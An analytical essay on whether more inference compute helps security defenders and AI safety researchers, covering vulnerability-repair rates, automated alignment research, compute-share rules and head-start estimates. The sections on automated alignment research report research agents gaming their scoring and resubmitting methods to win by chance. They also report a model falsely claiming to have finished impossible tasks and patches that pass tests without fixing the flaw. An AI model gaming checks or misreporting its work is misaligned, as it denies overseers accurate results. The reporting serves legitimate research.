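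Breunig's rule looks incomplete in this model too. When D is 1 and A is 0.5, a defender who repairs everything searches twice as hard as the attacker and faces a 14 per cent risk. If both sides search ten times harder, the defender still searches twice as hard, but the risk falls below 0.01 per cent.

The model covers one flaw, and real systems have many. If a system had 100 such flaws, each with a 0.7 per cent chance of being open and found by the attacker, the attacker would find at least one open flaw about half the time. The formula also treats the two searches as independent. If the defender's search instead found every flaw the attacker's did, the risk would drop to zero if the defender repaired them all, but would stay at 38 per cent if the defender repaired only 4 per cent of them.

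### What Glasswing's members found, and what maintainers fixed

Anthropic reported in May that Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after about a month. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic concluded that the slow part is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. The partners had a stronger model as well as free credits, so it's unclear from these results what extra tokens alone would have added.

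Outsiders can't see most of the partners' repairs, but Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws that it finds itself in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a critical review of this ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. By 2 November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. This gives a repair rate of 217 / (217 + 4,866), or about 4 per cent, which is the low value of f in the illustration.

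That rate almost certainly understates what maintainers will eventually do, because fixes lag behind reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries appeared after early September, and developers conventionally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. VulnCheck also used a narrower count than Anthropic's own dashboard (2026), which lists 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or 12 per cent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's count is higher because it includes flaws that maintainers fixed without answering the report. Neither count covers what partners such as Microsoft repair in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its sharp tone but is not evidence that its figures are wrong.

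Older reports are a fairer test because maintainers have had longer to act on them. A message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Even if all 629 patches known by November were for those early reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39 per cent of them in more than five months, less than the half that defenders need in the extended version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The true rate could be higher, because Anthropic had sent most of the early reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms, and it probably misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. If a quarter of the reports were false alarms, the maximum would rise to about 53 per cent.

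Even by Anthropic's count, the backlog of unpatched flaws is growing. Between late May and early November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports without a known patch, even if no new ones arrived.

Reviewers' time is scarce as well as maintainers' time. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that its models had found over 29,000 candidate flaws by October but people had reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic now lets projects ask for unreviewed reports, which saves its own reviewers' time but leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Poireault gives the example of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl and received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, of the 34 that curl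 had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were awaiting a decision. Anthropic's figure that 94 per cent of findings are genuine is based only on the one-sixth of its findings that outside firms had reviewed.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. This might mean that most of the flaws were little use to attackers, or that maintainers repaired them in time. The unrepaired ones remain a risk because others can find them too. In an earlier post, VulnCheck warned that attackers might discover and use some of Anthropic's findings before Anthropic reported them. By November the ledger marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, which suggests that separate searches often find the same flaws. This overlap helps defenders only if maintainers repair the flaws before attackers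 exploit them.

Firms that maintain their own code fix flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, about 100 a day. Anthropic says these customers were faster than open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually wait for volunteers. The customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was available to anyone, so their repairs didn't depend on privileged access.

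### What AISI found in its own systems

AISI ran the same kind of search on its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how its engineers spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for mistakes in a test copy of the platform. They assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data. Because the platform is custom, nobody else would have shared the cost of searching it.

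They tried three methods. In the simplest, a model read the source code and listed problems. In the second, an agent worked alone in the test environment and tried to reach data it was not authorized to access. In the third, a security researcher directed the model, approved each action, and followed up the most promising leads by hand.

Having the model read the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but also the most noise. Many of the reported problems were less serious than the model had rated them or impossible to exploit, and some were deliberate choices by AISI's engineers. Only the most experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered, so this method took the most human time, even though it was the easiest to set up. The other two methods both found a real weakness that let an ordinary user reach other users' work in five steps. AISI thinks a routine review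 would probably have missed it.

One model found this route for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens. Two weeks of a single experienced engineer's time would probably cost more than that, so free tokens would have removed one of AISI's smallest costs. AISI notes that it might have found more with a larger budget, but it would also have needed more of its engineers' time to judge the results.

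This weakens Withers's argument as it applies to systems of this kind, because most organisations can afford £1,000. But the defender is not necessarily safe, since an attacker with the same starting access could have found the same route for the same £150. AISI's advantages were that it searched first, knew the system well and could repair what it found.

### Whether more compute could also speed up repairs

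If models could also write the patches, extra compute would raise the repair rate along with the number of flaws found. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an encouraging result from a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which an AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61 per cent. If both percentages refer to all the planted flaws, the system repaired about four of every five it found.

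Real flaws seem harder to repair. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked the versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 available to approved security users to repair six serious and complicated flaws in real software. Some runs allowed a single try, some let the model improve its patch after an automated check, and others let it explore freely. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and left the program's behaviour otherwise unchanged.

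Few patches passed. The models often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that skilled engineers who know the code still have to supervise the work. They chose six particularly difficult flaws, so models probably do better on simple ones. Even so, maintainers have to review any patch they can't trust, which takes time they are already short of.

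*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws as a queue in which new ones arrive, defenders find and patch them, and attackers exploit those still waiting. In this model, a fixed defence budget leads to the fewest expected exploits when defenders balance it between finding and patching. The model assumes that defensive AI speeds up both activities, whereas Glasswing has so far sped up discovery much more than open-source repair. In an earlier queueing model, from *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the number of open flaws grows sharply if AI makes attackers four times faster but defenders no faster. Giving defenders AI that only finds flaws would leave their repairs nearly as slow as before.

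Compute can help with repair indirectly by making reports more reliable. Cornelißen runs a project that uses AI to search open-source software, and checks every finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the project's 120 findings. Those are Cornelißen's own figures, and the project is tiny compared with Anthropic's, but they suggest that maintainers can fix a much larger share of reports when the reports are fewer and well tested. AISI's engineers similarly got more useful results from agents that tried out an attack than from a model that only read the code.

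### When tokens are the shortage, and when repair is

A larger token budget most helps defenders who already fix nearly everything they find but can't afford to search enough. Mozilla and the large software companies do fix nearly everything they find, but many of them can pay for their own tokens and need early access to a strong model more than free compute. A competent security team at a small company, a university or a charity is a better candidate for a compute grant.

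The kind of work also matters. A full rehearsal of an attack on a company's network takes many tokens. Continuous monitoring may use even more, because a defender must watch the whole network all the time, while a search of one program needs repeating only when the code or the model changes. Withers's argument applies best to monitoring, since the compute it requires grows with everything the defender owns.

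Most volunteer projects would benefit more from money for people than from more compute. At $100 an hour, the $12,500 that Breunig calculated for one attempt at AISI's simulated attack would pay for 125 hours of a maintainer's time, or about 15 repairs if each took a working day. It could also pay someone to sort real reports from false ones. A patch protects only those who install it. If maintainers repaired 40 per cent of the flaws and half of their users installed the updates, the effective repair rate would be 20 per cent, and helping users to update would be worth as much as writing more patches.

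A provider could therefore tie each grant of compute to the recipient's backlog, offering more tokens only as repairs catch up. Anthropic already does something similar with its reports. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, it tries to agree with maintainers on a pace they can sustain before sending large numbers of findings, and it includes a draft patch when it has one. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) is a free service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. According to the page, many projects are overwhelmed, and those projects need more maintainers before they can use more scanning.

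## Whether more inference compute helps safety researchers

Safety researchers study whether AI models will cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of their work is alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend. Like the defenders of computer systems, they benefit from extra compute only if they can turn it into results, and those results have to be at least as valuable as what the compute would have produced elsewhere.

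### Ord's hope for expensive early systems

Ord sees one safety advantage in expensive inference. If the first AI systems to match human workers are cheap to run, companies will deploy them widely at once and spend the profits on chips to run more copies. If the systems cost more than the people they could replace, few companies will use them at first. Governments could then see demonstrations, and safety researchers could work with the systems, before AI transforms society.

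Researchers could study such a system or use it to do research. Studying it makes sense at almost any price, because they have to run a system to find out whether it deceives its users. But a laboratory gains little from paying $300 an hour for a system to do research if it can hire an equally good person for $150, unless such people are scarce or the system works much faster.

For some alignment research, agents already cost far less than people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put the inference cost of one research agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. So the expensive period that Ord describes has passed for this kind of work, if it ever came. People building more capable models can also use the same agents at the same price. An expensive period may still come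 for harder work, since OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem. But safety researchers would benefit during such a period only if the system's owner let them use it, and the owner might prefer to spend the compute on building a successor.

### Safety work with an automatic check

Extra inference compute helps most when something other than the model can check the answer, and safety tasks vary widely in how well they allow this. In the AISI paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place research tasks on a range from "crisp" to "fuzzy". Experts agree on whether someone has done a crisp task correctly, such as writing the code for an experiment, but may reasonably disagree about a fuzzy one, such as deciding what a paper's results imply.

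Looking for failures is mostly crisp once researchers have defined the failure. Suppose a model deceives its user in one conversation out of 10,000. An auditing agent would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. At 5,000 tokens each, the conversations would use 150 million tokens and cost between $600 and $3,000 at the prices of Claude Opus 5.5. With a tenth of the budget, the chance falls to 26 per cent. A grant of tokens would help the researchers directly, although a result of no deception would apply only to the kinds of conversation the agent tried.

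Agents are also well suited to running standard evaluations, which come with a scoring rule, and to reproducing published experiments, where they can compare their results with the original ones. Proposing new training methods takes more creativity, but researchers can automate much of that too if they have a trustworthy score to optimize.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described how they set nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to work on an open alignment problem. People may one day have to train models that are more capable than they are. Researchers imitate this by having a small model label training examples, some of them wrongly, and using those labels to train a larger model. They score a method by

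performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best student − teacher),

where "best student" is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the best student 80, a method that brings the student to 75 recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. The agents worked in parallel for another five days, sharing findings and code, and recovered 0.97. Anthropic says their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000 in tokens and model training, or $22 an hour for each agent. Two people working seven eight-hour days at $150 an hour would have cost about $17,000, so the agents achieved much more at a similar cost. The comparison somewhat favours the agents because they were free to invent methods, while the people mainly tuned existing ones.

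The agents also exploited the scoring. They could submit answers as often as they liked, and some changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a coding version of the task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the software.

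Trying the methods on other data and models is a better test. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding data, and another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but for now the experiment shows that compute can produce high scores on small models much more reliably than it can produce methods a developer would use.

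### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues built a stricter version in August. They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any result, and then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests whose questions the agents never saw, and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

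For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents didn't know about. The methods chosen for wider testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced safety researchers. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also overstated because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting an agent from a human idea made no difference.

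Cheating was less of a problem this time. A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

They also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, against 72 per cent for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet was trying to improve results on the same audit that produced the final score, so it may have learned to satisfy the audit more than to fix the underlying behaviour. Still, this experiment is the closest to what a developer would need, and an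 outside researcher couldn't have run it with any number of tokens, because only Anthropic had the early version.

### Tokens for agents and chips for experiments

A research agent uses inference compute to read, plan and write code. If its experiment involves training a model, the agent also needs training compute, which a guarantee of tokens doesn't provide.

The split between spending on inference and spending on training varies greatly. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, five agents working for the full 48 hours, each using $4 of tokens an hour, would use $960 of inference. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours, or $225 if a chip rents for $3 an hour, not counting the cost of scoring the models. In the weak-to-strong experiment, training probably cost more than inference. If those agents also used $4 of tokens an hour, their inference cost $3,200 and nearly $15,000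 went on other things, mainly training.

Some research needs hardly any training. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an agent looked for ways to make AI players cooperate in simulated games. It used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens in each round of reading results and editing code, while each test it ran used 5,000 to 10,000. By contrast, the agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), which worked on model design, not safety, used about 2,400 chip-hours over ten weeks. This came to 16 hours for each job, 32 times as long as Chen and colleagues allowed.

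These sums are small for a large laboratory, and many university groups can afford them. But safety experiments may become much more expensive. Chen and colleagues expect that some serious failures will appear only when agents work for days at a time, and that researchers will need many long runs to observe them. Large compute budgets would then matter more than they do today.

### Why more research can mislead

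Developers want to know whether the next model is safe enough to use, and no automatic check can determine this. Bowkis and colleagues call the answer an "overall safety assessment", which includes an estimate of the chance that the model is secretly pursuing its own goal. Researchers can't give a dangerous model the chance to do serious damage, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what those results imply about the real model.

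They also have to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same mistake. Suppose that a model has a dangerous flaw, that each test independently has a 20 per cent chance of missing it, and that there is a 5 per cent chance of a blind spot common to all the tests. The chance that n tests all miss the flaw is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ.

The remaining risk is 5.8 per cent after three tests and 5.0 per cent after thirty. The extra tests hardly help because nearly all of that risk comes from the blind spot the tests share. Someone who wrongly assumed the tests were independent would think that thirty of them had brought the risk close to zero.

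Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research makes such errors harder to catch. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and training them to please human reviewers removes only the errors that reviewers notice. This can happen even if no agent is sabotaging the work. Bowkis and colleagues also note that models already misreport ordinary tasks. When given an impossible programming job, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished it 29 per cent of the time.

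Wen and colleagues suggest that if agents found a general way for a weak supervisor to train a strong model, people could use it to train agents for work that nobody can score. Progress on checkable problems would then lead to progress on the others, but the disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that such a method is some way off. In the meantime, they expect the main shortage in alignment research to shift from ideas to good evaluations, and Anthropic describes measuring success in this field as "enormously challenging".

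This problem affects capability research less, because developers can usually measure whether a model has improved at mathematics or programming. The same agents and compute may therefore speed up capability research more than safety research. This is the strongest reason to reserve compute for safety instead of making it cheaper for everyone.

### Minimum shares and audited accounts

Most of the compute that could go to safety research belongs to the developers. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning far more capable AI over four years. Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to monitor their models' alignment, but it doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research.

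The AI Futures Project suggests legally requiring a company to devote minimum shares of its compute to certain uses, for example 70 per cent to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research. That would leave 5 per cent for everything else, so the main effect would be to slow capability research sharply. The minimum for safety research covers training as well as inference.

Enforcing rules on how companies use compute requires records that outsiders can trust. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job with its chip-hours, have AI and staff sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that auditors have to verify both that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims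 and that the company has no chips they can't see.

Larsen and Dean illustrate a shift in compute with invented but plausible accounts.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable, including customer data used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research with little effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
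| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, customers gain 32 points and safety research gains 7. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capability work from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They expect most of the benefit to come from that delay, which they would use to set up stronger rules.

### Gan's model of who should pay

A developer that gives safety research more compute has to take it from customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist, asks which choice reduces danger more for each unit of service that customers lose. The laboratory in his model starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. Progress from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months, and people might lose control of AI at any time during that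 period. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. A regulator wants to minimise the chance of catastrophe without depriving customers of more than 11.5 per cent of the service they would have received in those 18 months, or delaying any stage of progress by more than a year.

Suppose that all the extra safety compute comes out of the customers' share. If the shares stay constant, safety rises to 14.8 per cent of compute, customers' use falls to 35.2 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75 to 58 per cent. The chance falls further, to 51 per cent, if the laboratory instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and returns to 5 per cent by the halfway point in capability. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come, and customers lose less because there are fewer chips and weaker models at the start.

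Gan also reports a fall from 25 to 14 per cent for readers who think 75 per cent is too gloomy. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total danger over the period. The early-spending plan cuts H by about 49 per cent in both cases, so the two results are equivalent. The starting probability is an assumption, so the model is evidence only about the size of the cut.

That cut depends heavily on how productive safety research is. Tripling the safety share speeds up learning by only 37 per cent in the model, because half of all learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns. The extra learning still helps a great deal because Gan assumes that safety knowledge is very effective. He set its effectiveness so that a 12-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. The AI Futures Project gave the 40 per cent figure for a regime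 in which companies have to make a case that their models are safe, and Gan chose to treat that regime as a 12-month pause. With knowledge this effective, even the ordinary 5 per cent share removes nearly four-fifths of the danger by the end of the 18 months. If safety research were a quarter as productive, raising its share to 14.5 per cent would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 97.9 to 96.8 per cent. Gan's baseline also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts and that old safety knowledge works just as well on stronger models. Bowkis and colleagues' argument gives reason to doubt the last assumption.

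Taking compute from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives. In the baseline, this reduces danger by 25 per cent more per unit of compute than taking it from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes. If customers could eventually use more than 63.5 per cent of all compute, taking it from them sacrifices less for the same reduction in danger. Otherwise, capability research should give up compute too.

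This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. Once capability research takes more than 64 per cent of compute, taking safety compute from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much customers could use later. Anthropic's financial statements imply that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that the company should take extra safety compute from capability research. The 73 per cent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share might be below 64 per cent. His conclusion is still more plausible for a company that already turns customers away, since those customers include hospitals, security teams and outside safety researchers, who count the same as any other buyer in the model.

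### Safety work that also improves capability

A method that makes a model more obedient or more accurate also makes it a better product. Wen and colleagues tested their agents' method on data about which answers users find helpful, so success would have given Anthropic a more useful model as well as a way to supervise stronger ones. Someone could also use the system that Chen and colleagues built to try to raise programming scores by giving it programming tests. Compute reserved for safety research might therefore speed up progress in AI capabilities too.

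Gan tests this by assuming that each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. With safety at 14.5 per cent of compute, the chance of catastrophe rises only from 58.1 to 58.7 per cent. The increase is small partly because, in his model, faster progress also shortens the dangerous period. But the one-fifth figure is a guess, and it could be much higher for work on training methods.

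Larsen and Dean avoid having to estimate this by counting any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This rule closes the loophole, but the weak-to-strong experiment would probably have to compete for compute under the capability cap. The rule favours work such as audits over new training methods, although developers need both.

The AI Futures Project would let companies decide what counts as safety research but make them publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company would have little reason to do valuable capability work under the safety label, since its rivals could copy it. Publication would also spread useful safety methods. But some safety research, such as new ways to get past a model's safeguards, is dangerous to publish. A company that wanted to hide capability work would also try to fit it into the exceptions.

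### Relabelling other work as safety

A company that must devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety can also meet the target by relabelling other work as safety. Current record-keeping would make this easy. Anthropic based its 6 per cent estimate on best-effort labels from staff, and according to Gan it plans its compute as a whole rather than job by job.

In the longer web version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) list this kind of misclassification among the ways to cheat. They would have each company report describe about 30 projects labelled as outside capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each one used. If 10 per cent of that compute went to capability research, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one disguised project. If readers could recognise only one disguised project in five, the chance of exposing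 the company would fall to 45 per cent. Dean and Larsen also want legal penalties for false reports, which would give executives a reason to check the labels themselves.

They think that, with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried hard to deceive them. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, auditors could easily confirm a cut in capability research from 66 per cent to 20 per cent. But they could miss the entire 4 per cent that goes to safety and similar research in the "before" column. A cap on capability research is therefore easier to verify than a modest minimum for safety.

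A company could also meet its minimum honestly with work of little value, such as running the same easy evaluations repeatedly. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. A quarter of that would pay for about 77,000 experiments like the one with nine agents and a weak teacher, far more than researchers have good tests for. A minimum share would do more good if it started lower and rose as researchers developed evaluations worth running, and if some of the early money went to the people who design them.

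## How long an advantage lasts as inference gets cheaper

Defenders need time to repair what they find, and safety researchers need time to run experiments and judge the results. Rationing gives them that time only until everyone else can get the same capability. Others can catch up when the capability becomes cheap enough for a small budget, or when they find a comparable model that nobody rations.

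### The head start from price alone

Suppose that favoured users can just afford a certain result and everyone else has a budget R times smaller. If the cost of that same result falls by a factor of g each year, it falls by a factor of g^t in t years. The others can afford it when g^t = R, so the head start in years is

t = ln R / ln g.

With 50 million tokens for favoured users and 2.5 million for everyone else, R is 20. The table also shows R = 400.

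| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Head start when R = 20 | Head start when R = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 16 months | 31 months |
| 27-fold | 11 months | 22 months |
| 50-fold | 9 months | 18 months |
| 73-fold | 8 months | 17 months |

Multiplying the favoured budget by another factor of 20 only doubles the head start, so a provider can't create a very long lead just by giving favoured users much more compute.

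The figures apply to results that need the whole favoured budget. AISI's simulated attack on a company took at least 30 million tokens, 12 times the smaller budget, so at g = 50 the head start would be under 8 months. For a task that needs 5 million tokens, it would be about 2 months.

The formula assumes that the smaller budget stays fixed in dollars, that whoever holds it can buy a cheaper model as soon as one exists, and that costs fall smoothly. In practice, costs fall in jumps when developers release new models, so a predicted lead of nine months might end after five or last for a year.

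It also treats the ration as a sum of money. A cap in tokens works differently, because a lower price doesn't give a capped user any more tokens. That user gains only when newer models do more with the same number. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, quotes an AISI estimate from February that the length of hacking task a frontier model can complete with 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months. Since the larger budget lengthens the horizon sevenfold, capped users would need

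4.7 × log₂ 7 ≈ 13 months

to do what favoured users can do today. The wait would probably be shorter now, because the strongest models of spring 2026 were well above that trend. A token cap also binds only at the provider that sets it. For someone who can take their money to another provider, the first formula is the better guide.

### Why estimates of the price fall differ

Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. At R = 20, that range gives head starts of 5 to 16 months. The tenfold rate in the table is near the bottom of the range, so it is a cautious assumption.

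Portilla, who quotes these figures in his study for MIRI, made his own estimate from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of tests. For several scores, he tracked the cost of the cheapest model that had reached each one. He counted the tokens each model used as well as the price per token, since halving the price saves nothing if the model uses twice as many tokens. The median decline was 73-fold a year, compared with 82-fold in an earlier analysis of price per token alone.

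He also calculated an average that gave more weight to the scores where the trend line fitted best. It was about 32,000-fold a year, almost entirely because of one score that OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, was among the first to reach. That model was expensive per token and produced very long outputs, so almost any later model that matched it looked cheap by comparison. Without that score, the weighted average was 27-fold a year.

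Leaving out o1 makes sense for estimating a long-run trend, but a ration would usually cover cases like o1, where a new capability first appears in one expensive model. The cost of such a capability may fall fastest in its first few months, which would make the head start shorter than the 27-fold rate implies.

None of these rates comes from hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, allows a rough check. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released four months later, cost $6.12. That is a 2.5-fold fall, or about 15-fold a year. On another set of shared tasks, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. If that rate continued for a year, the fall would be about 9,000-fold. At R = 20, the head start would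 be 13 months at the first rate and 4 months at the second. Two pairs of models are too few to establish the rate, and these tasks were easy for the models, but the difference shows how much the head start depends on which cheap model happens to come out next.

### What makes inference cheaper

Inference gets cheaper for several reasons, and their effects multiply. If chips did twice as much inference per dollar, and a new model cost a fifth as much to run per token on the same chips and needed a fifth as many tokens, the cost of a task would fall 50-fold.

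Better hardware is one reason inference gets cheaper. A chip running a model often spends more time fetching the model's parameters from memory than doing arithmetic, so faster memory can raise its output even if its arithmetic is no faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that inference performance can improve much more than raw computing speed does.

Models have also become smaller for a given level of capability. Developers can train a small model on far more text than would make the best use of the training compute, which raises the one-time cost of training but makes every later run cheaper. Portilla estimates that models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months, relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute.

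Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash is a recent example. The Chinese technology news outlet 智东西 (2026), in *连夜实测智谱GLM-5.3-Flash*, describes it as better than GLM-5.2, which is twice its size and only ten weeks older. It costs a tenth as much as the full GLM-5.3. Part of the saving comes from a design that makes long texts cheaper to process, which matters for agents because they reread their records at every step.

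There are limits to how far models can shrink. Portilla cites research in which models below a certain size couldn't learn rare and complex tasks, no matter how much data they saw. If the hardest kinds of hacking are such tasks, their cost may fall more slowly than the cost of answering test questions.

Newer models can often finish the same job with fewer tokens, but cheap ones may need more. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* reports that the model generated 150 million tokens to complete the company's index, compared with a median of 64 million for models of similar price. Running the whole index still cost only $138.

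The remaining cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model to reproduce the outputs of a more expensive one. The developer can pay for long runs once, keep the good answers, and train a model to reach them with much less compute. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on many runs of o1. Developers with the largest budgets can therefore shorten their own head start, because their runs produce the examples that make the next model cheaper.

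Rivals can distil a model too, if they can collect enough of its answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. If Z.ai did distil them, it copied only part of their ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), scores GLM-5.2 at 21 on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known flaws, against 38 for Opus 4.8 and 41 for GPT-5.5.

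### The cost of an attack run

The $12,500 often quoted as the price of one AI attack on a company's network is too high. Breunig multiplied AISI's limit of 100 million tokens by $125 per million, the price of the text that Mythos Preview writes. But an agent reads much more than it writes, and Anthropic charged only $25 per million tokens for reading. Crosley, who had put the $12,500 in the title of his own post, later corrected the post and described the figure as a ceiling.

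AISI's July prices are far lower. A run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The $85 is 85 cents per million tokens, well below even Anthropic's list price of $5 per million input tokens for those two models. The difference presumably comes from the discount providers give on text a model has recently processed, which makes up most of an agent's input.

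Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus, so Crosley scales up the Opus price and estimates "a few hundred dollars" per run. The calculation gives about $425, one twenty-ninth of the usual figure. AISI has published prices only for models that did not complete the attack. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its first ten attempts, so at $425 per run, each success would have cost about $1,400 on average. A later version succeeded in six of ten, which would bring the average down to about $700.

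The correction lowers other estimates of the cost of long runs. At Opus 5.5's list prices, 50 million tokens cost between $200 and $1,000, but with the same mix of reading, writing and discounts as in AISI's runs, they would cost about $35. The lower cost further weakens Withers's argument and makes people's time a larger share of the cost of defence, since $425 would pay a maintainer for only about four hours at $100 an hour.

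### The open-weight lag

A developer's caps don't cover open-weight models, so favoured users lose their head start when one of those models reaches the capability, however large the users' budget was.

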